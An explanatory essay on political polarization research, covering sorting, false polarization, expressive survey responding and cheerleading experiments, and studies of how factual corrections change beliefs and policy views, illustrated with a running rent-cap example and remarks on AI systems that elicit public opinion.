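Political scientists have argued for decades about whether the American public has become more divided on the issues or has instead undergone *sorting*, in which people keep their opinions but move to the party that shares them. Suppose a city has 100 voters, half of whom support a rent cap, and two parties of 50. The cap has 30 supporters in one party and 20 in the other. After some voters switch to the party that shares their view, the numbers are 45 and 5. The gap between the parties has grown from 20 percentage points to 80, even though nobody has changed their mind about the cap.

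Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, review the evidence for and against the claim that the public has polarized. The political scientist Morris Fiorina, who doubts the claim, argues that the public has not split if as many people as before choose the middle of the scale or say they don't know. Young and colleagues object that this measures how extreme opinions are, not how divided, since a public in which everyone strongly agreed would have nobody in the middle but would not be divided. On the other side, DellaPosta found that Americans' opinions on different issues have become more closely linked, so people who disagree about one issue are less likely than before to agree about another.

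Young's team tried to avoid the effect of sorting by grouping people by their answers instead of their party. They took 14 questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and used an algorithm to divide respondents into two clusters, each with answers as similar as possible. They then measured the average gap between the clusters on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024. Nearly all of the rise came between 2008 and 2020, and the gap shrank slightly after that. Almost all of the movement was in the left-leaning cluster. Sorting increased too, since people in each cluster became more likely to identify with the expected party.

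This method removes the effect of people changing parties, but the gap could still grow without opinion on any single issue becoming more divided. Suppose voters are split evenly over a rent cap and over parking charges, and their views on the two are unrelated. The algorithm can separate them on only one issue, so the average gap is 0.5. If everyone who supports the cap later supports the charges and everyone else opposes them, the gap is 1, though both issues are still split evenly. But people would then also be more alike within each cluster, and Young and colleagues found almost no change in the spread within clusters. So Americans' opinions probably became more divided on individual issues, as well as more closely linked across issues.

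Their values may not have moved apart by the same amount. Some of the 14 questions are about facts, such as whether slavery and discrimination have made it hard for Black Americans to leave the lower class. Others are about policies, on which people with the same values can disagree, as Ana and Ben do.

Political labels also exaggerate the distance between the parties. In *A political spectrograph*, only 7 of 231 Republicans placed themselves left of centre, and only 10 of 392 Democrats right of it. When the researchers scored the same people on their policy views, the parties overlapped. The Democrats were consistently liberal, and the Republicans were only weakly conservative. People may call themselves conservative partly to show which side they are on.

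The United States is an unusual case to generalise from, because it has just two large parties of about equal size. Young and colleagues applied their method to 76 countries and found that the gap between clusters grew by less than 0.001 a year, and that the spread within clusters also grew. They found no clear evidence that the world's publics are polarising.

### What each side supposes about the other

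*False polarization* means believing that the other side's views are further from one's own than they are. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* gives an example from a study in which Americans rated the importance of features of democracy, such as fraud-free elections, from 0 to 100. Democrats averaged 90.2 and Republicans 88.6. Yet Democrats expected their own party's ratings to be 32 points higher than Republicans', and 39 points higher in a second study. Republicans also thought their own side valued democracy more.

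These ratings probably overstate how much the parties agree, because the items are abstract. Two people who both want elections free of fraud could still disagree about whether voters should have to show identification. But vague wording does not explain why people's guesses about the other party's ratings were so far off, since the guesses were about the same items. Some people may have guessed low to insult the other party.

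Using data from the 2016 election, Huang (2023) found in *Political Perception in a (Falsely) Polarized Era* that people with more extreme values misjudged the distance between the parties more. This is a correlation, so extreme values could lead to the misjudgment or result from it.

Koudenburg and Kashima (2021), in *A Polarized Discourse*, distinguish between thinking that opinions differ and thinking that society has split into opposing camps. In one of their studies, 460 Dutch people imagined that a topic such as refugees or carbon emissions came up at a neighbourhood barbecue. Those who thought opinions differed widely expected a less harmonious conversation, but expected to feel less anger, disgust and contempt. Those who saw opposing camps expected to feel more of these emotions, whichever side the speaker took, and were more inclined to avoid the topic.

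The links were weak. An increase of one standard deviation in seeing people as divided into camps was associated with 0.13 points more avoidance on a seven-point scale. People who dislike political talk may be quicker to see camps. But if seeing camps does make people avoid a topic, the belief could sustain itself, because those who stay in the discussion would then look even more like two camps.

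### What happens when people see the real answers

In *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance*, Markant and colleagues (2025) tried to correct people's misperceptions of the other party by showing them what its members had said. The study, run in March 2025, included 483 Democrats and Republicans. Participants first guessed, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much a typical member of the other party would support four violent and six undemocratic actions. Compared with answers from a 2022 survey, Democrats overestimated Republicans' support by about 41 points for violence and 46 for undemocratic practices. Republicans overestimated Democrats' support by about 25 and 32 points.

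A control group then saw only their own guesses. The other participants saw their guesses next to the real average, which was shown alone, with a bar covering the middle 75% of answers, or with a dot for each person who had answered. Finally, everyone reported their own support for the ten actions. The table gives the estimated difference from the control group, in points out of 100.

| What participants saw | Own support for violence | Own support for undemocratic practices |
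|---|---|---|
| Average only | −2.6 | −3.1 |
| Average and a bar | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| Average and every answer | −4.3 | −5.7 |

Markant and colleagues had expected the dots to weaken the effect by drawing attention to the few extremists. They suggest that participants instead noticed how many dots were at zero. People shown the bar may have seen that their guess fell inside it and concluded they were right.

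The effects are small and depend somewhat on the method of analysis. They appeared in a statistical model, planned in advance, that allows for differences between people and between questions. A simpler test showed no overall difference among the four groups. The charts also did not increase the share of people who rejected every violent or undemocratic action. They lowered support only among people who already had some.

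Participants' picture of the other party seemed to change much more. When Markant and colleagues asked them to recall the other party's average on five of the actions, their answers were 13 points lower than their original guesses for violence and 38 points lower for undemocratic practices. But this tested memory, and someone can remember a chart without believing it. One participant wrote that the Republicans in the survey must have lied because they knew people would shun them for telling the truth. Others cited events since 2022, which may have been a fair objection because the survey was nearly three years old. Participants whose guesses had been further off trusted the data less.

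The earlier experiments that Markant and colleagues review had mixed results. Several reduced support for violence or undemocratic practices, and one did so only among people whose guesses had been far off. Others changed what people thought of the other party but not what they themselves supported. In an experiment by the political scientist James Druckman, the effect disappeared when participants also read that opinion polls are uncertain. News reports often include a sentence like that, so a correction that worked in an experiment might not work outside it.

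Markant's experiment took place in one session, so it cannot show whether even the small changes lasted until the next day. A follow-up would need to measure people's beliefs about the other party as well as their memory of the chart.

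## Experiments that separate belief from group loyalty

If people misreport their beliefs out of group loyalty, surveys will show disagreement where there is none. One participant in the experiment by Markant and colleagues suspected that Republicans had lied to the pollsters. Such misreporting would distort survey results, so researchers have tested versions of this suspicion. Hannon, who thinks much political disagreement is only apparent, draws on three bodies of research.

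He argues that affective polarization has grown: Americans dislike the other party much more than they used to, but have hardly moved apart on the issues. He cites the political scientist Lilliana Mason, who asked people about six issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control, and found that whether they called themselves liberal or conservative explained only a small part of their answers. He also discusses expressive responding in surveys. He argues that many voters have no stable opinions about policy, and that they join a party because people like them belong to it and then support whatever it supports.

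These arguments are in tension because people who misreport their beliefs must have beliefs to misreport, while people without stable opinions may not. Hannon acknowledges this and replies that each explanation may hold for different issues. He does not claim that most political disagreement is insincere. His claim about the issues looks weaker now than when he made it, because Young and colleagues found that Americans' opinions did move apart, mostly between 2008 and 2020.

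An AI that consults the public would need to know whether people are hiding an opinion or don't have one. It might uncover a hidden opinion by asking in private. But if Dan has no opinion about rents, a private interview will only get him to make one up.

### Payments for correct answers

In 1988, a national survey asked Americans whether unemployment had improved since 1980. The rate had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% under a Republican president. More than 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked whether partisans would still disagree about such facts if they had a reason to be accurate.

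Two experiments used national samples of 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each person estimated five economic facts, such as the unemployment rate or the federal debt, with a time limit to stop them from looking up the answers. Some people got $1 or $2 for each correct answer. In 2008, others got no money but read an appeal to answer as accurately as they could.

*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two similar experiments. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019) reviews both teams' results.

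| Experiment | Reason to be accurate | Partisan gap without it | Partisan gap with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues, first | Lottery entry worth about 17 cents per correct answer | 12 | 5 |
| Bullock and colleagues, second | 10 cents to $1 per correct answer | 15 | 6 |
| Prior and colleagues, 2004 | $1 per correct answer | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| Prior and colleagues, 2008 | $2 per correct answer | 9.9 | 3.8 |
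| Prior and colleagues, 2008 | Written appeal | 9.9 | 3.4 |

The teams measured the gap differently. Bullock's team placed every answer on a scale from most Democratic to most Republican and took the difference between the parties' averages, as a percentage of the scale. Prior's team took the percentage of answers that were wrong in a way that flattered the respondent's party and subtracted the percentage wrong in the other direction. The estimates from Prior's team are also less certain, because each compares two groups of only about 200 people.

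When Bullock's team offered $1 per answer, its highest payment, the gap between the parties shrank by 80%. But the gaps were modest even without payment. On most of these questions, the parties were much closer than they had been on unemployment in 1988.

Bullock's team also paid some people a smaller amount for admitting they didn't know. Suppose a correct answer pays $1 and "don't know" pays 25 cents. Someone would then earn more on average by saying "don't know" only if her best answer had less than a 25% chance of being right. According to Bullock and Lenz, the real payments were set so that anyone with some idea of the answer would do better to guess. People chose "don't know" for 15% of answers when it was unpaid and 46% when it was paid. Some may have preferred a small certain payment to a gamble, but many seem to have been guessing in their party's favour about things they knew they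 didn't know. Hannon reports that this combination of payments cut the gap by 80% to 100%.

A smaller gap does not show that people had been insincere. Suppose someone asks Dan whether a rent cap in another city reduced the supply of homes, and he says it did not. He could have reached that answer in several ways:

- *Cheerleading:* he knows that supply fell and says otherwise to support his side.
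- *Congenial inference:* he doesn't know, so he searches his memory and stops at the first example that suits his group.
- *An honest shortcut:* he doesn't know, but thinks his group is usually right about housing.

Only the cheerleader misreports a belief. Payment could change the answer in all three cases, because it gives Dan a reason to think harder as well as to be honest. Prior and colleagues found that rewards reduced bias only among people who knew a fair amount about politics. Those people may have been holding back what they knew, or they may have been better at working out an answer once they tried.

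### How much of the gap is expressive

Later research suggests that expressive responding explains a smaller share of the gap between the parties' survey answers than the first experiments indicated. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarises a reanalysis by the political scientist Matthew Graham, who combined 44 American studies from 25 articles. The gap averaged 19% of the answer scale. Payments, appeals and other methods meant to reduce expressive responding brought it down to 14%.

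Payments alone reduced the gap by about 6 points, close to the 7 and 9 points in the experiments by Bullock's team. The gaps in the other studies started larger, so a similar reduction left more of the disagreement. A figure such as "60% of the partisan gap" therefore depends heavily on which questions the researchers asked.

Graham also found that Democrats' and Republicans' average answers had a correlation of 0.81 across the 242 questions before any treatment. The two parties mostly agreed on which numbers were high and which were low, even though researchers had picked these questions because they expected partisan bias.

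If loyalty causes expressive responding, strong partisans should do it more. Graham found little sign that they do. He also found no clear evidence that educated people do it more, though they should know more of the facts that someone answering out of loyalty would have to deny. Researchers can measure the effect, but its cause is less well understood.

### Catching people in a false answer

The clearest evidence of cheerleading comes from a question that anyone could answer by looking at two photographs. Donald Trump claimed that his inauguration in 2017 had drawn a bigger crowd than Barack Obama's in 2009. Good Authority's *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* describes Schaffner and Luks's survey of 1,388 American adults, who saw a photograph of each crowd during the controversy. Half had to say which photograph came from which inauguration. A Trump supporter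 who had never seen the pictures might honestly have thought the fuller one showed Trump's crowd. The other half had to say only which photograph had more people in it.

According to Bullock and Lenz, 15% of Trump voters chose the emptier photograph, compared with 2% of Clinton voters. People can answer this question without searching their memory, so congenial inference is an unlikely explanation. If about 2% of each group clicked the wrong photograph by accident, roughly 13% of Trump voters gave an answer they could see was false. PsyPost's *Expressive responding* (2024) reports a replication in which Republicans were again more likely than Democrats to choose the wrong photograph.

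This method works only when no honest person could hold the belief in question, which is rare. People also answered at a time when the president himself had made the answer a matter of loyalty, and even then 85% of Trump voters answered correctly.

Graham's collection also includes a comparison of Florida voters' survey answers with official records of how they had voted. After Republican politicians attacked voting by mail in 2020, a sizeable share of Republicans who usually voted by mail said in a survey that they usually voted in person. A few may have misremembered, but the errors matched the party's message.

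Hannon also takes contradictory answers as a sign that people are cheering for their party. In a survey of about 500 Americans, more than a quarter of liberals agreed both that Obama's policies had already produced a strong economic revival and that Republican laws had made a strong recovery impossible. Both statements favor Democrats, but people who rush through a survey may also agree with almost anything that sounds right.

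### Beliefs that survive the tests

Other false claims seem to be sincerely held. Bullock and Lenz describe an experiment by the political scientist Adam Berinsky on the rumour that Obama is a Muslim. He let some people finish the survey five minutes early if they rejected the rumour. Among Republicans offered this incentive, 42% still endorsed it, compared with 44% in a control group. But saving five minutes may not have been enough to change the answer of someone who enjoyed insulting Obama.

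Berinsky also used a *list experiment*, which lets people admit to a belief without telling the researcher that they hold it. One group reads a list of statements and reports only how many they believe. A second group gets the same list plus the statement about Obama. If the first group believes 2.0 statements on average and the second 2.4, about 40% of people believe the extra one. Berinsky's estimate for Republicans was 37%, compared with 44% who endorsed the rumour when asked directly. The gap would mean that 7% were cheerleading, but list experiments are imprecise, and Graham found no clear evidence of cheerleading in any of those he reanalysed. Bullock and Lenz add that anonymity might lead some people to drop the claim and others to admit to it, and that these effects might cancel out.

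Graham and Yair (2023) found that people who confidently believed fraud decided the 2020 presidential election tended to still believe it when asked again, which is unusual for political misperceptions. Confident belief in Trump's earlier claim that millions of people had voted illegally in 2016 was not stable in this way. The stability of the 2020 belief counts against the idea that these respondents had no settled view, but it does not prove sincerity on its own, because a loyal person could repeat the same insincere answer every time.

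Peterson and Iyengar found that cheerleading inflated partisan differences only modestly. Dolan (2020) reports similar conclusions in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*. Hannon replies that Peterson and Iyengar offered less money than earlier researchers and asked about more divisive topics. He adds that turning down money can be a way of showing commitment. For example, someone who treats loyalty to a politician as sacred could show it by refusing a reward for the disloyal answer. This could well happen, but it makes the cheerleading theory hard to test, because it can count both partisans who change their answers for money and those who don't as cheerleaders.

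Expressive responding can vary over time, even on the economy, where Graham's reanalysis found some of the strongest evidence of it. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* reports a newer study by Graham, which suggests that the partisan gap in views of the economy after the 2024 election may have been sincere.

What people do with their money and their health is better evidence than what they tell a pollster. Bullock and Lenz review several studies of this kind:

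- *Spending:* one study found that people spent more after their party won the presidency, but later work traced this mainly to odd data from one state in one year.
- *Investment:* managers of mutual funds favoured companies run by people from their own party, which shifted about 7% of assets and lowered their returns.
- *Health:* Republicans were less likely to enrol in insurance under Obama's health care law, and parents seemed to vaccinate their children more when their own party held the presidency.

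People seldom give up investment returns or health insurance just to make a point to a researcher, so these choices can rule out mere cheering for a party. They don't show a person's motive, though. A Republican might refuse insurance under Obama's health care law because he thinks the insurance is bad, because he objects to the law in principle, or because he doesn't want to be the sort of person who uses it.

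### Whether paid answers are the honest ones

All the payment experiments assume that people who change their answers move closer to what they believe. The philosophers Neil Levy and Robert Ross have suggested that payment may instead move answers away from belief, because a respondent might know what the researcher considers true and say it for the money without believing it.

Hannon thinks this is a serious concern in general but not for these experiments, because the questions had no obvious "mainstream" answer, and some correct answers favoured the Democrats and others the Republicans. Bullock and Lenz argue that if people assume professors want liberal answers, payment should change answers most when the correct answer helps the Democrats. But in the experiments by Bullock's team, payment had a larger effect when the correct answer helped the Republicans.

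That is good evidence against the idea that people were simply giving liberal answers for cash. It is weaker evidence against another version of the objection, in which people report an official figure that they distrust. The written appeal used by Prior and colleagues does not settle this, even though it reduced bias about as much as money did without paying anyone. They began the appeal by telling people that the government gathers a lot of economic statistics and that the researchers wanted to know whether this information was reaching the public. Someone who thought the government's unemployment figure was fake could have given it anyway to be polite.

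The objection that paid respondents may just give the answer they think the researcher considers correct matters most where the two sides trust different sources. A Republican and a Democrat may both accept the official price of petrol, so we can learn something about their beliefs by paying them to report it correctly. But paying people to say that an election was fair mostly tests whether they know what the researcher thinks. Some experiments avoid this problem by paying for correct predictions, since nobody can look up the answer and later events settle it.

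An AI could also ask Ana both what the city's housing office expects to happen to supply and what she expects. If she gives 0.8 for the office and 0.2 for herself, she knows the official forecast and rejects it. If she had been asked only one paid question, 0.8 might have been recorded as her belief.

Prior and colleagues call their results "bad news for survey research, but good news for democracy," because many partisans can acknowledge inconvenient facts. In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman examine whether the evidence supports this optimism. The benefit to democracy depends largely on what people do outside the survey. If Dan knows that a cap would cause a shortage but votes and campaigns as though it would not, his knowledge does not help the city.

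### When the group changes what its members think

Loyalty can affect what people think as well as what they say, and asking them in private will not remove its effect on their thinking. Hannon describes an experiment by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, who asked Democrats and Republicans about two welfare programmes, one very generous and one very stingy. Both groups approved of either programme when they read that their own party supported it. The participants insisted that they had judged the programmes on their merits.

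Hannon concludes that Cohen's participants were displaying allegiance. But they could also have been using the party as an *informant*, a source whose claims they took on trust. A Democrat who reads that her party supports a stingy programme might assume that it has some advantage the description leaves out. Hannon cites the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who found little support for the idea that voters use a party's general outlook as a shortcut. This makes it less likely that the participants were using the party as an informant, but it does not show what they were thinking.

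In the rent model, Dan supported the cap in public for his group's approval, despite a private score of −4. Suppose instead that he learns his group supports the cap, concludes that its members know something about housing, and lowers his estimate of a shortage from 0.8 to 0.3. His private score becomes 4 − 3 = +1. He supports the cap publicly in both cases, but he would vote for it in secret only in the second.

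Loyalty can also affect how people judge evidence. *Identity-protective cognition* means assessing evidence in a way that protects one's standing in a group, often without noticing. In a typical test, researchers show both sides the same study and ask how good it is. If people rate it higher when its conclusion suits their side, this looks like bias. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) pooled 51 experiments on partisan bias, with more than 18,000 participants, to compare liberals with conservatives, and found bias in both.

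But people with no loyalties at all can produce the same pattern, if they start with different beliefs. Suppose Ana and Ben both read a study which concludes that caps reduce supply. Both think that 70% of such studies are sound and report the truth, while the other 30% are worthless and reach either conclusion half the time. Ben already thinks that the chance of a shortage is 0.8, so for him the probability that this study is sound is

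*0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.56 / 0.71 ≈ 0.79*

Ana starts at 0.2, so for her it is

*0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.14 / 0.29 ≈ 0.48*

Ben thinks the study is probably sound, and Ana thinks it is slightly more likely to be worthless than sound. If the study had reached the opposite conclusion, their ratings would be reversed. A researcher might accuse them both of defending their own sides, though each has reasoned correctly from what they already believed.

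Ana also learns from the study, even though she rates it so poorly. Her estimate of a shortage rises from 0.2 to about 0.59, above the 0.4 threshold at which she stops supporting the cap. So evidence can still change people's minds when they disagree about its quality.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by first asking people for their forecasts, then comparing people from different groups who gave the same forecast. If they still rate the study differently, prior beliefs about supply cannot be the whole reason, although they might hold different beliefs about the researchers who wrote it. Randomly varying which group endorses the study would also help, but as in Cohen's experiment, the endorsement may itself give people information about the study.

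Explaining the results by prior beliefs does not fully rule out a role for loyalty, because loyalty can shape those beliefs. Ana may have started at 0.2 because, out of loyalty, she had spent years reading only tenants' groups. Her disagreement with Ben would still be about facts, and evidence could still settle it.

### Whether loyalty is one of a person's values

If Dan supports the cap only to avoid abuse from his friends, his public position is preference falsification, and asking him privately reveals what he thinks. He would be glad to answer without his friends watching.

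But people also care about their groups when nobody is watching. A member of a tenants' union may think a rent strike is unwise and still want to take part if her neighbours do. If an interviewer asks her alone whether to strike, she will say no. That answer is true, but it leaves out her wish to stand by her neighbours if they strike, which she may consider more important than her opinion about strikes. An AI that treated her private answer as her real view would discard part of that view.

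Her loyalty is a value because she wants to stay loyal to her neighbours, and would want to even if they never found out whether she had. Dan wants his friends to react well, so without them he would have nothing left to want.

Asking people directly whether they are being loyal may not work, since Cohen's participants denied that their party had influenced them. Changing the circumstances in which people answer is more promising. The table shows how Dan would answer in secret for each of three reasons he might publicly support the cap.

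| Why Dan supports the cap in public | In secret | In secret, after convincing evidence of a shortage | In secret, after his group turns against the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants approval | Opposes | Opposes | Opposes |
| He trusts his group's forecast | Supports | Opposes | Opposes |
| He thinks he should stand by his group | Supports | Supports | Opposes |

A secret ballot identifies the man who wants approval but doesn't distinguish between the other two. Evidence about supply can distinguish them if the person shown it believes it. Without the last column, an AI might confuse the loyal man with Cara, who also supports the cap in secret and despite a shortage, but would keep supporting it after the group changed its mind. Real people will often have more than one of these reasons.

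Even when an AI can identify loyalty, it has to decide how to count it. Suppose 1,000 members of a tenants' association will support whatever its committee of five supports. If the AI counts their loyalty like any other reason, five people's opinions about rents get the weight of 1,005. The outcome could then depend on how well each side is organised rather than on how many people would benefit. Loyalty can also be circular. If two friends each want only what the other wants, adding up their wishes produces no answer.

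On the other hand, the members may have chosen the committee because they trust it, much as voters choose a representative. Removing the effect of their loyalty would replace a decision they deliberately handed over with 1,000 separate guesses. The AI's designers would also be taking a side in a value disagreement, favouring people who think of politics as a matter of individual opinion over people who think they owe something to a union, a church or a family.

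Reporting the parts separately is one way to avoid taking that side silently. The city council could learn how many people support the cap because of its effects on rents, and how many support it only as long as their group does. The council would still have to decide how much weight to give the second group, but the people affected could see that decision and object to it.

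## Experiments that give people facts

An eliciting AI that knows what people privately want could tell them a relevant fact and then ask again. Researchers have long run experiments like this, including the German ones on rent control. To learn about a conflict from such an experiment, researchers need to measure whether people's beliefs changed and whether their policy views changed as a result. If Ana still supports the rent cap after receiving a study of supply, she may have changed her forecast but kept her view, or she may not have read the study.

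*Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reviews this method in economics and explains why researchers should ask for people's beliefs both before and after giving them the facts. Asking beforehand can uncover effects that cancel out in the average. In one of its examples, people learned their real place in the income distribution, which some had overestimated and others had underestimated. If the news raised support for redistribution by 6 points in half of them and lowered it by 6 points in the other half, the average effect would be zero, although everyone had responded.

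### Cases where beliefs moved and attitudes stayed

Americans who overestimate the number of immigrants also tend to view immigration less favourably. If the overestimate causes the hostility, correcting it should make people more welcoming. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven experiments that tested this, typically by telling people that, according to the Census Bureau, about 12 in every 100 people in the United States were born abroad. Sides writes in Good Authority that Americans in an earlier study had put the figure at 28. In one experiment, estimates fell by 6 points among people who read the correct figure and by 11 among people whom the researchers explicitly corrected. But views of immigration did not consistently change.

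A 2016 draft by Hopkins and colleagues shows that a single experiment could have been misleading. Participants chose a preferred level of immigration on a scale from 1 (increase it a lot) to 5 (decrease it a lot). In 2006, people who only guessed the number of immigrants averaged 3.51, and people who guessed and then saw the correct figure averaged 3.74, so the correction seemed to make people less welcoming. In 2008, people who only guessed averaged 3.83 and people who read the correct figure averaged 3.53, so the information seemed to make people more welcoming. Two experiments in 2010, with 1,863 people in total, together showed no clear effect. People whose guesses were furthest from the truth did not respond more to the correct information than the rest.

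Perhaps their view never depended on the number. Lee and colleagues noted, in discussing online abuse, that people tend to overestimate small groups of all kinds. Someone who guesses 28 percent may have a fairly accurate picture of her town but be bad at turning it into a percentage, so learning that the figure is 12 percent would not change that picture.

Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, tested corrections during the 2016 presidential campaign, when people had strong reasons to defend their candidate. More than 4,000 people took part in the first experiment. Some read a news article about Donald Trump's convention speech, in which he described a country with rising crime. Others read the same article with a fact-check citing FBI figures that showed violent crime had fallen sharply. In a third version, Trump's campaign chairman disputed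 the figures, and in a fourth he added that the FBI could not be trusted. A control group read about birdwatching.

Participants then rated how crime had changed on a five-point scale, with higher numbers for a larger increase. In one of the two samples, Trump supporters who read only his claims averaged 4.17. Those who also read the fact-check averaged 3.31, and those who read the chairman's attacks on it averaged about 3.6. The fact-check moved their answers towards the FBI figures even though they rated the article as less accurate and less fair with the fact-check in it. But it had no significant effect on how favourably they viewed Trump.

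Nyhan and colleagues ran the second experiment on the night of the first presidential debate. Everyone read Trump's statement that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio, and half also read that unemployment had fallen in both states. The correction made supporters of both candidates more accurate. Five days later, Trump supporters who had read it were slightly less likely to think he had won the debate, but no less likely to plan to vote for him.

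An unchanged vote is weak evidence about values. A voter may care a lot about crime, accept that it has fallen, and still prefer Trump because of taxes or judges. She may also have already assumed that politicians exaggerate. To find out how the fact affected her views on crime, a researcher would need to ask her about policing or prison sentences.

### Cases where attitudes followed

For *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 Americans between January 2011 and August 2012, recruiting them through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. About half used interactive tools that showed them their place in the income distribution and what they would have earned if growth since 1980 had reached everyone equally. They also saw a chart in which the economy grew faster when top tax rates were high, and a slide explaining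 that only the largest 0.1% of estates paid the estate tax.

| View | Without the information | Effect of the information | Gap between liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 28.5% | +10 points | 28.5 points |
| Preferred tax rate on the richest 1% | 30.2% | +0.9 points | 10.2 points |
| The minimum wage should rise | 69.0% | +3.3 points | 32.6 points |
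| The estate tax should rise | 17.1% | +35.7 points | 17.4 points |

The information made people more worried about inequality but hardly changed what they wanted to do about it, except on the estate tax. Support for raising that tax tripled, and the increase was twice the gap in support between liberals and conservatives.

Most people had been badly wrong about who pays the estate tax. In an earlier survey that Kuziemko and colleagues cite, 49% thought most families did. When the researchers asked a new control group to pick the share of families who pay it from seven options, 12% chose correctly, slightly fewer than would be expected from random guessing.

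This new round, with 1,777 people, also tested how much of the effect came from the fact itself. One group saw the original slide, which had a picture of a mansion and a remark that the tax could help "level the playing field". Another group read the same fact in four dry sentences.

| Version | Increase in people who knew the correct share | Increase in people who wanted a higher estate tax |
|---|---|---|
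| Mansion and appeal to fairness | 32 points | 29 points |
| Four dry sentences | 38 points | 11 points |

More people learned the fact from the dry version, but far fewer changed their minds about the tax. So the fact alone seems to account for about 11 of the 29 points, and the picture and the appeal to fairness for the other 18. The picture may also have carried some information, because it shows how rich the people who pay the tax are. But the appeal to fairness is an argument about values, or at least a reminder of values people already held. An AI eliciting people's views could get very different answers about the tax depending on how its designers illustrated the same fact.

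To see whether the change lasted, Kuziemko and colleagues wrote to 1,039 participants a month later, and 145 answered the survey again. Among them, the effect on support for the estate tax had shrunk from 34 points to 20. Many information effects fade more than this, but with so few replies the estimate is rough.

Some facts about immigration seem to change attitudes as well. PsyPost's *Researchers uncover a simple way to positively affect attitudes towards immigration* (2020) describes an experiment in which people estimated five statistics about immigrants in the United States, including how many there were and what share were unemployed or in prison. The half who then saw the correct answers became more supportive of legal immigrants and less likely to say that immigrants had brought the country more disadvantages than advantages. Kustov and Landgrave (2023), in *Informing Voters About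 Immigration Policy Fosters Pro-immigration Views*, raised support for more open policies by telling people how difficult it is to immigrate legally.

### Why some facts change policy views

A fact is most likely to change what someone wants if it bears directly on something she already cares about. Haaland and colleagues mention a study in which households learned whether their wells contained unsafe levels of arsenic, and many switched to safer ones. They already wanted safe water but didn't know whether their wells provided it. Similarly, someone who opposes the estate tax because she thinks it burdens ordinary families might change her mind if she learns that it doesn't. But someone who worries that immigrants will lower her wages can accept that there are fewer of them than she thought and still worry.

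The size of people's errors matters less. In a study by the political scientist James Kuklinski and colleagues, people were very wrong about who received welfare and how much of the budget it took up, but correcting these beliefs did not change their preferences. Kuziemko and colleagues suggest that racial stereotypes about welfare may explain this.

Other factual beliefs can also affect whether learning a fact changes someone's view of a policy. A person may come to see inequality as a serious problem and still oppose a programme because she expects the government to misuse the money. In one of Kuziemko's follow-up experiments, about 90% of people agreed that politicians in Washington work to enrich themselves and their largest donors. The researchers asked a randomly chosen group questions about things people dislike in government, such as lobbying. This lowered their trust in government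 and their support for food stamps, public housing and aid to the poor. Their support for the minimum wage did not fall, perhaps because employers pay it rather than the government.

When Kuziemko and colleagues showed another group how food stamps and the minimum wage affect a poor family's budget, support for both policies rose. So when one fact doesn't change people's views, their remaining disagreement may be about another fact rather than about values. A conversation, including one with an AI, could address that fact.

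Information about what immigrants are like does not always change people's views either. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) gave Americans correct information about Mexican immigrants' use of welfare, and it had little effect on their attitudes. The paper's subtitle refers to "shifting goalposts", which would mean that people who lose one reason for their view move on to another. They may have had both reasons all along, even if the switch looks like bad faith. A researcher could distinguish the two by asking people in advance for all their reasons, and what they would want if each one turned out to be mistaken.

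### Moving in parallel

Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues from a series of randomised experiments that nearly everyone moves a little towards the information they receive, whatever side they start on. *Parallel updating* is when opposed groups respond to the same information by moving in the same direction by similar amounts, so the gap between them remains. In an example that Yale Alumni Magazine's *Don't argue, just talk data* quotes from Coppock, people learn that free school lunches reduce the dropout rate. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another support free lunches. If the news adds 5 points to each, support rises to 75% and 35%, and the groups are still 40 points apart.

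Coppock argues against the theory that people twist unwelcome evidence until it strengthens their existing view. In a 1979 study, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper concluded that people with opposing views could each find support in the same body of evidence and so grow further apart. Coppock replies that the evidence for this backlash comes from weak research designs, and that better designs reverse the conclusion. The first experiment by Nyhan and colleagues fits his claim. In the sample described above, the fact-check lowered ratings of the change in crime by 0.86 points among Trump supporters and 0.61 among Clinton supporters, compared with Trump's claims alone. Opposing groups do not always update by similar amounts, though. In Müller and Gsottbauer's study of rent control, left-wing respondents revised their forecasts more, and the gap narrowed.

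People who still disagree after receiving one piece of information could be disagreeing about facts or about values. In the rent model, suppose the evidence comes in separate pieces, each twice as likely to appear if the cap will cause a shortage as if it will not. Each piece then doubles the odds a person gives to a shortage. Ana starts at a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, so one piece moves her to 1 to 2, or 0.33. Ben and Cara start at 0.8, or 4 to 1, and move to 8 to 1, or 0.89.

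| Pieces of evidence | Ana's score | Ben's score | Cara's score | Gap between Ana and Ben | Gap between Ben and Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.0 | −4.0 | +4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | +0.7 | −4.9 | +3.1 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −5.4 | +2.6 | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| 5 | −4.9 | −5.9 | +2.1 | 1.0 | 8.0 |

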